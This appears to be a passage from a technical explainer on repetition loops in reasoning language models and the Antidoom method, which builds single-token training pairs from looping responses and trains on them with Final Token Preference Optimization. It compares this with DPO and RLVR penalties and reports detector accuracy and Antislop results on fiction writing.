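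The second version is imprecise for reasoning traces because it penalises every token in a repeated run, including any equation that the model restates for good reason. It also doesn't specify what the model should have written instead, so the probability it removes goes to whatever other tokens are likely under the model. Duan and colleagues observe that looping came back with reasoning models despite such remedies, and they attribute this to the trial and error in the traces.

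### Preference training on whole responses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does show the model a better alternative. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. The loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

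Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives a whole response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. The loss falls as the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the preferred response grows relative to the same ratio for the dispreferred one.

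To use DPO against loops, a developer pairs a response that loops with one that finishes. The pairs can be collected in advance, which keeps training cheap. The trouble is that the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens:

$$\log\pi(y|x) = \sum_t \log\pi(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})$$

DPO therefore lowers the probability of every token in the looping response, including the sound reasoning before the loop, such as the correct counts of 33 and 19 in the invented trace. If the preferred response began with the same words, the increase and decrease would cancel for those words, but two separately sampled traces soon diverge.

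The thousands of tokens inside the loop contribute little to the training signal. The gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, and $p$ is close to 1 once a loop has set in. Most of the signal comes from tokens the model was unsure about, wherever they occur in the response. One of them may have started the loop, but the loss doesn't distinguish it from the others.

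### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for repetition

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to a problem, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A response stuck in a loop earns no credit for correctness, so training already discourages loops if some of the other responses succeed.

Making the reward depend on length can encourage repetition. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a reward that depended partly on length, learned to pad its traces on hard questions with repetition. A penalty on repeated n-grams (runs of $n$ tokens) shortened the traces and improved scores. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole response.

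Some models need such a penalty. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) describes training a model of the same size to adjust the length of its answers to medical questions. Without an n-gram penalty, training collapsed into loops and accuracy averaged 13%, compared with 56% with the penalty. Qwen2.5 models did not need the penalty when trained the same way.

It can also do harm. The reward in *HAPO* (2025), a method for teaching models to reason concisely, has this form:

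$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] + w\,r_{\text{length}} - w_{\text{rep}}\,\rho$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the share of the response's tokens that lie in repeated 3-grams. With $w_{\text{rep}} = 1$, a correct answer loses half its reward if half its tokens lie in repeated 3-grams, and 3-grams recur constantly in any long calculation. Adding the penalty lowered accuracy by about 5% on GSM8K, 8% on MATH500 and 9% on AIME 2024. *HAPO* suggests that longer n-grams and a smaller weight might work better. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a penalty on 5-grams, and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a penalty only when repetition exceeds a threshold.

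Choosing these settings takes trial and error, and every trial takes a lot of compute because the developer has to keep generating new responses as the model changes during training. Looping responses add to the compute because they always run to the maximum length.

### What Liquid AI did before Antidoom

Liquid AI combined preference training and reinforcement learning in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which it released in January 2026. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* gives the loop rate after each stage of training, on what the company calls representative prompts:

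| After this stage | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning traces | 15.74% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example traces | 14.98% |
| DPO | 4.32% |
| RLVR | 0.36% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, barely helped. Labonne says in his talk that those examples contained no doom loops, so clean examples are evidently not enough to prevent them. For the same reason, he doubts a small model could learn to avoid loops just by imitating a larger one.

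For the DPO stage, the model generated six responses to each prompt, five with random sampling and one with greedy decoding, which was the most likely to loop. Another language model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. According to the January post, a looping response became the dispreferred one regardless of its score. Labonne describes a simpler rule, under which the lowest-scoring response was dispreferred whether or not it looped. This stage cut the loop rate by 71%.

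RLVR with an n-gram penalty early in training then removed 92% of the remaining loops. Liquid AI does not report a run without the penalty, so the correctness reward may account for much of the reduction. It also does not describe its loop detector or the temperature it used.

Even so, Liquid AI's documentation recommends running this model with a repetition penalty of 1.05. It also recommends a low temperature of 0.1, which makes loops more likely.

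### The gap that remained

The final rate of 0.36% is lower than the 1.4% and 1% that Liquid AI later reported for Antidoom, so Antidoom was not the first method to reach loop rates that low. This doesn't show that the older procedure works better, because the models differ and the prompts and detectors may too.

Labonne says the older procedure used about a million prompts for the DPO stage, which means generating and scoring some six million responses. Reinforcement learning ran in separate branches for different skills, and the final model merged 25 checkpoints. This work also served other purposes, so not all of it should be counted as effort spent on reducing loops. But a developer who only wanted to remove loops from an existing model had no easy way to get the same result.

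Antidoom doesn't need a judge, a reward or correct answers. It collects its training data once, before training starts, and trains only on the token that begins the repetition. Liquid AI reports that, for the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint, generating the data took about an hour on eight GPUs and training took one to two hours on a single GPU.

Reinforcement learning is still useful, since RLVR also teaches a model to solve problems. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short FTPO stage between supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. A model that loops less at that point should also waste fewer of the responses that RLVR requires, which take a lot of compute to generate.

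## Finding the token where a loop begins

Antidoom builds its training data from the model's own looping responses. Each example contains the text up to the first repeat, the rejected token and the chosen tokens. Liquid AI outlines the pipeline in its post, but most of the exact settings below come from the technical report on the Jais 3 models. The Jais 3 team used the same prompt set and an unmodified loop detector, but some of its other settings may differ from Liquid AI's.

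### Prompts and responses

Antidoom does not need answers, so its prompt set, antidoom-mix-v1.0, contains only questions and tasks. The Jais 3 team used a snapshot of 474,229 prompts from 14 public datasets. The eight largest datasets each supply about a tenth of the prompts. They include mathematics problems (MetaMathQA), programming tasks (Evol-CodeAlpaca), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), questions about medical research (PubMedQA) and people's conversations with chatbots (LMSYS Arena).

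The team dropped prompts longer than 2,000 tokens and told the model to think step by step before giving a final answer. The model generated up to 8,192 tokens per prompt at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.4, where loops are most frequent. Liquid AI also generates at low temperature. SourcePulse's *antidoom*, a third-party summary of the code repository, includes an example command that sets the temperature to 0.01, which is almost greedy decoding. As the model generates text, the software records the 20 most likely tokens at every position and later takes the chosen tokens from these records.

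A limit of 8,192 tokens is enough for most loops because a training example ends where the loop starts, and the detector needs only enough copies after that point to confirm the loop. The limit excludes loops that begin after 8,192 tokens, which can occur in long reasoning traces.

Liquid AI stops generating responses once it has 20,000 pairs, each consisting of one rejected token and one or more chosen tokens. If 10% of responses loop and each loop yields one pair, that takes about 200,000 responses. A model that seldom loops takes longer and may never yield 20,000 pairs. Lazaridis and colleagues followed the procedure with two models and collected 20,000 pairs from Qwen3.5-4B but only 2,080 from Gemma 4 E4B.

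### How the detector works

Comparing every passage in a response with every other would be slow, so the detector takes a 16-character sample, called a fingerprint, every 128 characters and looks for the same text nearby. The distance between the two occurrences is a candidate for the loop's period, the length of the passage that repeats. The period can be anything from 1 to 1,024 characters. The detector confirms a loop if it finds at least four copies in a row of a passage of that length, covering at least 60 characters in total.

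The 60-character rule matters for short units. The number 10000 satisfies the four-copy rule because it contains four zeros in a row, but it isn't a loop. Under the 60-character rule, a one-character unit needs 60 copies and a five-character unit needs 12. Units of 15 characters or more need only four copies, which always cover at least 60 characters. A model can therefore restate a sentence once or twice without the response being counted as a loop.

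The invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5 shows the procedure at work:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both. So the count is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Wait, does that still include the multiples of 15? Let me check. So the count is 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. Wait, does that still include…

Suppose the model writes the passage from "So" to "check." four times. Including spaces, the first two sentences are 96 characters long and each copy of the passage is 99.

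1. The first fingerprint is "There are 33 mul". It never occurs again, so it gives no candidate.
2. The second fingerprint starts at character 129, inside the first copy of the passage. It is ". Wait, does tha", and the same characters occur again 99 characters later. The candidate period is 99.
3. The detector compares successive stretches of 99 characters and finds four identical ones. Together they cover 396 characters, so it confirms a loop.
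4. The second copy of the passage starts at character 196, with "So". This is the rejected token.

Strictly speaking, the repetition starts two characters before "So", because the full stop and space after "both" and "check" also match. If the detector chose the token at the first repeated character, it would reject the full stop, and training would discourage the model from ending its sentence. To avoid this, the detector skips tokens that contain only punctuation or whitespace.

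### Why the first repeat

All four copies of the passage start with "So", but only the second "So" becomes the rejected token. The first was a good choice because the model had counted the multiples but not yet combined the counts, and "So the count is" led to new working. Lowering the score of "So" there would teach the model not to draw conclusions. The second "So" only begins a repeat of a passage already in the text.

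The third and fourth are also mistakes, but they make worse training examples. By then the repetition has started to reinforce itself, so the alternatives have lost probability and the model's ranking of them is a less reliable guide to sensible continuations. A model trained only on those positions would also learn to leave loops but not to avoid starting them.

At the second "So", there is no way to tell whether the model will loop or restate one sentence and move on. The pipeline waits until four copies appear and then goes back to the first repeat, so a sentence that the model restates once stays out of the training data.

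### Choosing the alternatives

Liquid AI takes the model's highest-ranked alternatives at the rejected token's position, filters out "short or non-alphanumeric noise", and keeps up to 20 as the chosen tokens. Using several spreads the probability among them. With only one, training might replace one overtrained token with another.

The Jais 3 team describes the selection in more detail. It starts from the 20 recorded tokens and removes the rejected token and any variant that differs only in capitalisation, such as "so", which could start the same sentence again. It then recalculates the probabilities of the remaining tokens at the sampling temperature and drops any token with less than 1% of the probability of the most likely one.

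This threshold is stricter than it looks because a low temperature stretches the gaps between logits. With $z_{\max}$ as the logit of the best remaining token and $z_c$ as the logit of another candidate, the candidate stays if

$$e^{(z_c - z_{\max})/T} \ge 0.01, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad z_{\max} - z_c \le T\ln 100 \approx 4.6\,T$$

In the invented example, "So" had a logit of 2, "Then" a logit of 1 and "Subtract" a logit of 0. After "So" is gone, "Then" is the best remaining token and "Subtract" is 1 below it. Whether "Subtract" becomes a chosen token depends on the temperature at which the response was generated:

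| Sampling temperature | Largest gap allowed | Probability of "Subtract" relative to "Then" | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.005% | no |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.7% | no |
| 0.3 | 1.38 | 3.6% | yes |
| 0.4 | 1.84 | 8.2% | yes |

At the two lower temperatures, the pair loses the one token that leads straight to the answer. Under the same rule at a temperature of 0.01, the largest allowed gap would be about 0.05, and hardly any tokens except the top alternative would be kept. That would largely defeat the purpose of having several chosen tokens. Liquid AI's post gives no threshold, so its own selection may well keep more tokens.

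Liquid AI's filter for non-alphanumeric tokens can also remove correct continuations, such as a minus sign or a bracket in the middle of a calculation. The Jais 3 team mentions discarding only whitespace at this step.

### Rebalancing the data

A few tokens, such as " the" and "Wait", start a large share of all loops. They would otherwise dominate the training data, and suppressing them too strongly makes the model reason worse, so Liquid AI evens out the data before training.

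The post does not give a formula, but the Jais 3 report does. Let $m$ be the median number of pairs per rejected token. A token that occurs in more pairs than that gets a reduced weight when the software samples the training set:

$$w = \left(\frac{m}{\text{count}}\right)^{0.3}$$

This is what the formula would do to Liquid AI's counts for the early LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint if the median were 10, which is an assumption:

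| Rejected token | Pairs | Weight | Pairs × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 2,277 | 0.20 | 447 |
| " So" | 902 | 0.26 | 234 |
| "Wait" | 511 | 0.31 | 157 |
| A token at the median | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Weighting with an exponent of 0.3 reduces " the" from about 4.5 times as common as "Wait" to about 2.8 times. This ratio does not depend on the assumed median, which cancels out. Compared with a token at the median, " the" goes from 228 times as common to 45 times. An exponent of 1 would have given every token above the median the same total weight, so the training set would no longer have reflected where the model fails most often.

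In practice the effect is probably weaker than in the table. For each model, the Jais 3 team sampled 12,000 pairs from a pool of about 16,000 to 24,000. If no pair can appear twice, a sample that large has to include many of the common ones, whatever their weights.

Overcorrection is a risk because the training pairs show each word only at positions where it started a loop, and never at the far more numerous positions where the same word was right. Given hundreds of pairs against "Wait", a model could learn to recognise when "Wait" leads nowhere. It could also make "Wait" less likely everywhere, which satisfies the same pairs and is easier to learn. The model would then check its work less often and miss errors it used to catch. The same change to "So" would take away a common way of moving from working to conclusion, and the model needs " the" to write almost any English.

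An experiment by Lazaridis and colleagues suggests that the danger is real, although they edited a model directly instead of training it. They switched off the parts of Gemma 4 26B that were most active during long stretches of self-correction, which removed the loops that came late in long responses. But when asked to list the 151 original Pokémon, the edited model looped in five of eight attempts, while the unedited model never did. The parts they switched off were apparently useful for other tasks.

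Frequent tokens also cause problems in ordinary preference training. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a small set of very common tokens dominates the gradients in DPO, and that excluding them from the preference score improved two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Antidoom could not exclude them entirely, because " the" starts more loops than any other token.

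The chosen tokens need similar treatment, because if "But" were an alternative in thousands of pairs, training could make it the new default. The Jais 3 team partly reduced the counts of the most common chosen tokens by removing them from some pairs. Finally, it dropped pairs with no chosen token left and pairs with contexts longer than 6,000 tokens (4,096 for one model). This left between 10,530 and 11,486 pairs per model. None of them shows a loop that starts more than 6,000 tokens into the context, so for later loops the method relies on the model generalising from earlier positions.

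### Loops that the detector misses

Lazaridis and colleagues compared the results of Antidoom's detector with human judgements on 81 responses, most of them lists written by Gemma 4 models. The reviewers, who had not seen any detector's results, judged 44 responses to be repetitive. Antidoom's detector flagged 27 responses, 26 of which the reviewers had also judged repetitive. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that were repetitive, was 96%, but its recall, the share of repetitive responses that it flagged, was only 59%. The one false positive was a long row of separator characters.

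Twelve of the 18 misses were lists whose entries had all become the same. For example, when asked for the 88 constellations, Gemma 4 E2B wrote "48. Volans", "49. Volans" and so on to the end. A reader would call this a loop, but the number changes on every line, so no unit repeats exactly. The other six misses were long blocks of text that recurred far apart.

These figures depend heavily on the kind of text. Lazaridis and colleagues chose the sample to include many difficult cases, and their own detector, which has a rule for such lists, found 82% of the repetitive responses. But on 400 responses by Qwen3.5-4B to prompts from Antidoom's set, Antidoom's detector flagged 181 and theirs flagged 74, probably because theirs looks for exact repeats of at most 40 tokens.

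A verbatim detector also misses loops in which a model repeats a thought in new words. *Anti-DEGR ToolKit*, Quazim0t0's set of tools that builds on Antidoom for very small models, gives the example of a model that recommends carrots as a substitute for carrots and then writes the same sentence about potatoes. Quazim0t0 published loop rates of 0% for models whose output a reader would still have called repetitive. In another case, the period check missed copies that were nearly identical but alternated slightly.

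The upper limit of 1,024 characters excludes longer cycles, probably including a 228-word one that jiguack's *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* reports in a trace by Qwen3.5-9B. Raising the limit would help only up to a point, because at roughly four characters per token, four copies of a 5,000-character passage take up about 5,000 tokens, more than half the budget for a response.

Other measures do not need exact copies. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) counts the share of sentences that contain at least one keyword from a list associated with going in circles. This can detect hesitation however the model phrases the rest of the sentence. But it does not distinguish useful changes of course from pointless ones or identify a single position at which to correct the model, so the exact detector is better for building training pairs.

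When the detector is used to build training data, a false alarm is worse than a miss, because a false alarm trains the model away from a good token, while a miss only loses one example out of thousands. High precision with modest recall is therefore a sensible choice. When the same detector measures the loop rate after training, however, misses make the rate look lower than it is. Lazaridis and colleagues applied Antidoom's training to Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on the same 400 prompts. The detector no longer found any loops, but of the 181 responses that had looped before, 113 still ran until they hit the token limit. Some of these may have been legitimate reasoning that needed more tokens, and others may have contained repetition that the detector missed.

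The problem may begin before the loop that the detector finds, because a model can repeat ideas before it repeats words. Duan and colleagues observed that text such as "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try…" often comes before a loop of repeated sentences.

### Whether the alternatives are any better

The pipeline doesn't check that a chosen token leads to a correct answer, or even that it avoids the loop. The alternatives come from the same model, given the same context. If the model is stuck because it can't work out the next step, its other likely tokens may be "But", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", and each could lead back to the same passage. In the invented trace, "Then" could lead out of the loop or back into it, and at a low sampling temperature it would be the only chosen token of the three.

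On the other hand, any token that sometimes leads to a finished answer is better at that position than one that starts a loop. At low temperature, the model would probably write the rejected token again if it came back to the same point, so training against it there risks little. Any harm would come at other positions, where the rejected token was right and training has made it less likely too.

The software could check each chosen token directly by letting the model continue from it and discarding the token if another loop followed. This would require the loop detector but no correct answers. For 12,000 pairs with ten chosen tokens each, it would take 120,000 continuations, fewer than the roughly 200,000 responses needed to collect the pairs at a loop rate of 10%. A single continuation per token would be a noisy test, and tokens that led to the same idea in new words would still pass.

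## How Final Token Preference Optimization changes one decision

FTPO has to reverse the model's preference at each of these positions and otherwise leave the model unchanged. It uses one loss for both goals, which depends only on the logits at the end of an unfinished text. Its inventors designed it to improve models' fiction writing and tested it against DPO on that task.

### A method for removing clichés

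In *Antislop* (2025, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026), Paech, Roush and colleagues set out to remove "slop", the words and phrases that language models use so often that readers recognise the text as machine-written. They had each model write 2,000 pieces from story prompts and compared the frequency of every word and phrase with its frequency in human writing. Google's 12-billion-parameter model gemma-3-12b used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do.

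Their first remedy was a sampler that checks the text for banned phrases as the model writes. When one appears, the sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. This removed every banned phrase without harming the writing. But the backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000, which is a good reason to train the change into the model instead.

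The sampler also supplies the training data. Each time it backtracks, it has the text so far, the token that would have started the phrase, and the plausible alternatives. One of the paper's examples looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | A request for a story, and a reply that begins "Once upon a time, Princess" |
| Rejected token | "Elara" |
| Chosen tokens | "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya", "Isolde" |

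Antidoom's pairs have the same three parts, but Antidoom rejects tokens for a different reason. "Elara" is rejected because it is on a list compiled from thousands of stories, whereas Antidoom rejects a token only for starting a repeat within the same response.

The context matters because a token is often only part of a word. If a model splits "Elara" into "El" and "ara", the rejected token is "El", which also begins "Eleanor". When Paech and colleagues banned the first tokens of 8,000 patterns in every context, gemma-3-12b's score for writing quality fell from 68 to 28 out of 100. FTPO also acts on the first token alone, but it trains only on contexts where the unwanted phrase came next.

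### The loss

Let $z_j$ be the logit that the model in training gives token $j$ at the end of the context, and $z_j^{\text{ref}}$ the logit that the reference model gives the same token. The rejected token is $r$, and $C$ is the set of chosen tokens. Each chosen token $c$ has a gap

$$\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$$

which is positive if the chosen token outranks the rejected one. The preference term pushes every gap up to a margin $m$:

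$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c\in C} w_c\,\text{softplus}(m-\Delta_c)}{\sum_{c\in C} w_c}, \qquad w_c = \text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Softplus$(x) = \log(1+e^x)$ is close to 0 when $x$ is far below zero and close to $x$ when it is far above. "Clamp" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The weight $w_c$ is therefore 1 while the rejected token is more likely, then falls linearly to 0 as the chosen token's lead grows to the margin. With the default margin of 2, a chosen token drops out of the loss once it is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as the rejected token at temperature 1.

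Two further terms tether the logits to the reference model. Let $T$ contain the rejected token and all the chosen tokens, which the paper calls the targets, and let $N$ contain the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j\in T}\max\bigl(|z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\,0\bigr)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N}\bigl(z_j - z_j^{\text{ref}}\bigr)^2$$

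Here $|T|$ and $|N|$ are the numbers of tokens in the two sets. A target logit can move by $\tau$ in either direction at no cost, and beyond that the cost grows with the square of the excess. The other logits have no free movement. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_{\text{target}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \lambda_{\text{nontarget}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

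The defaults are $\tau = 0.5$, $\lambda_{\text{target}} = 0.05$ and $\lambda_{\text{nontarget}} = 0.4$.

The Jais 3 team kept all of these constants and the same tether. Its preference term differs in one detail, since it divides by the number of chosen tokens instead of the sum of their weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C} w_c\,\text{softplus}(m-\Delta_c)$$

Suppose that nine of ten chosen tokens already lead the rejected token by 2 or more and the tenth is level with it. In the Antislop form, the nine drop out of both sums and the loss is softplus(2), or 2.13. In the Jais 3 form, the nine count as zeros in the average, so the loss is 0.21. The loss therefore stays high in the Antislop form while even one token is far short of the margin, but shrinks in the Jais 3 form as more tokens pass it. With a single chosen token, the weight in the Antislop form cancels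 out, so the loss keeps its full unweighted value until the token reaches the margin, then drops abruptly to zero.

*Auto-Antislop*, Paech's documentation for the Antislop code, also lists an overall scale for the preference loss, with a default of 0.1. This setting appears in neither formula, but it matters for reproducing the method because lowering it makes the tether stronger relative to the preference loss.

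### One pair before and after training

In an example pair with one chosen token, scored in the Jais 3 form, the rejected token starts with a logit of 10 and the chosen token with 8.5. Training lowers the rejected token's logit to 9 and raises the chosen token's to 9.8.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected logit | 10 | 9 |
| Chosen logit | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Gap | −1.5 | 0.8 |
| Softplus of 2 minus the gap | 3.53 | 1.46 |
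| Weight | 1 | 0.6 |
| Preference loss | 3.53 | 0.88 |
| Target tether, times 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 |

The tether penalizes only the part of each logit's movement beyond 0.5. The rejected logit has moved by 1 and the chosen logit by 1.3, so the excesses are 0.5 and 0.8. Their squares, 0.25 and 0.64, average 0.445, and multiplying by 0.05 gives about 0.02.

If no third token has a higher logit, greedy decoding now picks the chosen token instead of the rejected one. In sampling, the rejected token's share of the two tokens' combined probability falls from 82% to 31% at temperature 1 and from 99% to 6% at temperature 0.3.

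The tether barely penalizes a change of this size. Even moving each logit by 1.75, which reaches the full margin, would add a penalty of only 0.08, compared with 2.1 for moving each logit by 7. The tether therefore lets training reverse a ranking but heavily penalizes a large overshoot.

The tether on the rest of the vocabulary is the tighter one in that shifting all those logits by 1 adds 0.4 to the loss. But because the term is an average, moving one unrelated logit by 1 in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens adds only 0.000004. The tether guards against general drift but does little to protect any single unrelated token. General drift is the more likely side effect, though, because all the logits depend on the same weights, and a change that moves a few of them tends to move many others.

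A more serious limit is that the loss covers only the last position of each training context. It therefore has no term that keeps the model using "So" where it is the right word.

### Why the tether uses logits

Many preference methods keep a model close to its reference with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

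$$D = \sum_k p_k^{\text{ref}}\log\frac{p_k^{\text{ref}}}{p_k}$$

Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a change to one token's logit changes the probability of every other token. Suppose training corrects the ranking only by lowering the rejected logit from 10 to 8, in a vocabulary of three tokens:

| Token | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
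| Rejected | 10 | 8 | 78.6% | 33.1% |
| Chosen | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.5% | 54.7% |
| Unrelated | 7 | 7 | 3.9% | 12.2% |

The unrelated token's probability has tripled although its logit has not changed. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a logit is $p_k - p_k^{\text{ref}}$, which is 0.122 − 0.039 = 0.083 for this token, so a KL penalty would push its logit down. In a real vocabulary, the penalty would push on every token in this way, changing weights that the model also uses elsewhere. FTPO does not push on the unrelated logit because its squared error is zero.

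Paech and colleagues chose logits for this reason. They want a large correction, because a cliché is usually the most probable continuation by a wide margin, and a large correction shifts a lot of probability between tokens. Liquid AI describes the result as a "KL-like" term that omits softmax.

A KL penalty also has advantages. Readers notice how often a token appears, and only a KL penalty would resist the tripling in the table. Squared error also penalizes harmless changes. Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, yet it would add 0.4 to the non-target term. On the other hand, squared error preserves the odds between tokens that training has no reason to touch, while a KL penalty would change those odds to bring the overall probabilities back. Paech and colleagues varied the strength of their tether but did not run FTPO with a KL penalty instead, so they support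 their choice of logits with an argument rather than a direct comparison.

### Several alternatives

Suppose "Elara" has a logit of 10 and each of the four other princess names has 8.5. At temperature 1, and ignoring all other tokens, the model writes "Elara" 53% of the time and each of the others 12%. The outcome of training depends on how many of them it raises:

| Logits after training | "Elara" | "Madelyne" | Each of the other three |
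|---|---|---|---|
| "Elara" 9, "Madelyne" 9.8, others unchanged | 20% | 44% | 12% |
| "Elara" 9, all four others 9.8 | 10% | 22% | 22% |

If training raises the probability of only one alternative, such as "Madelyne", the model will overuse that name instead. Raising all four alternatives avoids this and also makes "Elara" less likely, because more of the names competing with it have higher scores.

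Under greedy decoding the model still takes only the top name in a given context, so the benefit then comes from variety across contexts.

Paech reports that an Antislop pair typically has four or more chosen tokens, and the published configuration discards pairs with fewer than four. The Jais 3 team set no minimum, so some of its pairs may have had only one chosen token and lacked this protection.

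### What DPO does with the same pair

DPO normally compares whole responses, which spreads its signal over thousands of tokens. It can also train on final tokens, with "Elara" as one response and "Madelyne" as the other. The DPO loss then becomes much simpler. Both tokens have the same softmax denominator, so the difference between their log-probabilities is just the gap between their logits:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta - \Delta^{\text{ref}})\bigr)$$

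Here $\Delta^{\text{ref}}$ is the gap in the reference model. The loss depends on how far the gap has moved, whereas FTPO's preference term depends on which token is ahead. DPO also has no margin at which it stops. For a pair that starts with a gap of −1.5, this is how strongly the loss still pushes on the gap, compared with the start of training:

| Gap | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
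| −1.5 (start) | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 93% | 36% |
| 2 | 83% | 6% |
| 10 | 48% | almost 0% |

At a gap of 2, FTPO's preference term has switched off. DPO with a β of 0.1 still pushes at 83% of its initial strength, although the ranking changed long ago. This fits the measurements by Paech and colleagues, in which the logits kept moving away from the reference throughout DPO training.

A β of 1 solves that problem, but DPO's push can then fade while the rejected token is still ahead. If the rejected token starts 6 ahead, the push falls to 6% of its initial strength by the time the lead has narrowed to 2.5. The strongest habits would therefore be the least likely to change. In a test with 1,000 banned patterns, DPO with a β of 1 suppressed 74.7% of the banned phrases and lowered writing quality by less than 1%. FTPO suppressed 94.4% with a similarly small loss of quality. At lower values of β,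 DPO clearly damaged the writing.

### Results on fiction

For their main comparison, Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with both methods on the same pairs. They used lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns and set β to 0.1 for DPO. They then had each model respond to 1,000 new story prompts. GPT-5 graded these stories for writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded separate stories of about 30,000 tokens.

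| Model | Phrases suppressed | Writing quality | Long stories | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 67.8 | 51.3 | 59.0% | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 55.9% | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 4,000 patterns | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 56.5% | 88.0% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 59.2% | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 54.1% | 84.7% |
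| DPO, 4,000 patterns | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 54.9% | 86.1% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 57.1% | 86.4% |

FTPO did better than DPO on every measure at every list size. With 8,000 patterns, FTPO's suppression was only two points better, but DPO lowered writing quality by 13 points and FTPO barely lowered it. The gap was widest on long stories, where repetition can build up the most. With the longest list, DPO nearly halved the long-story score.

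As a side effect, FTPO lowered the MMLU score by 3.1 points with 2,000 patterns, and DPO lowered it by 4.9. Oddly, the drop was smallest for both methods with the longest list of patterns.

The choice of β makes the table somewhat unfair to DPO, which could have kept its writing quality at a higher β while suppressing fewer phrases. The results also depend on when training stops. These runs stopped when chosen tokens outranked rejected tokens about 85% of the time, a measure called chosen-win. In a separate test, Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b to increasingly high chosen-win levels. FTPO came close to 100% with little loss of quality, whereas DPO's quality dropped sharply after about 40%.

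Liquid AI stops Antidoom training at about 35%, a level at which DPO had not yet done much harm in the fiction test. FTPO's greatest advantage over DPO therefore appears in a range that Antidoom training does not reach.

The paper has no DPO runs for its two other models. With 1,000 banned patterns, FTPO suppressed 89.5% of the phrases in Mistral-Small-3.2, and the writing quality score rose slightly, from 72.9 to 74.6. Llama-3.3-70B tended to become repetitive and produce garbled text under this kind of training, so Paech and colleagues trained only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits. This kept the losses small, at about one point in writing quality and less than one on MMLU and GSM8K, but FTPO suppressed only 66.4% of the phrases. Since Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the three models, it remained unclear whether FTPO would work well at larger scales.

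A useful correction should also leave the rejected word available where it belongs. Paech and colleagues tested this by asking for a story that contained a banned phrase exactly three times, and report that their methods still allowed such phrases when the prompt required them. For Antidoom, the equivalent would be a model that stops using "Wait" to restart an argument but still writes it after finding an error.

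*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives further evidence of how widely the change spreads. It measured how heavily models rely on a few stock phrases to open their sentences. Telling models to avoid clichés mostly failed, and in one case the share of these openers rose from 32.5% to 53.8%. Only a Gemma model trained with Antislop improved. Its concentration halved in English, but its most common Spanish opener remained unchanged. Training on English text evidently didn't change the same kind of habit in Spanish. Antidoom might likewise leave loops in languages or tasks that its training prompts don't cover.

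### What happens without the safeguards

To test which parts of the loss protect the model, Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b on 10,000 pairs under different settings. Each run was set to stop at a chosen-win of 95%. They recorded how far, on average, the logits had moved from the reference model's.

| Setting | Writing quality | Phrases suppressed | Chosen logits | Rejected logits | Other logits |
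|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 67.9 | 84.5% | +1.23 | −3.93 | −0.26 |
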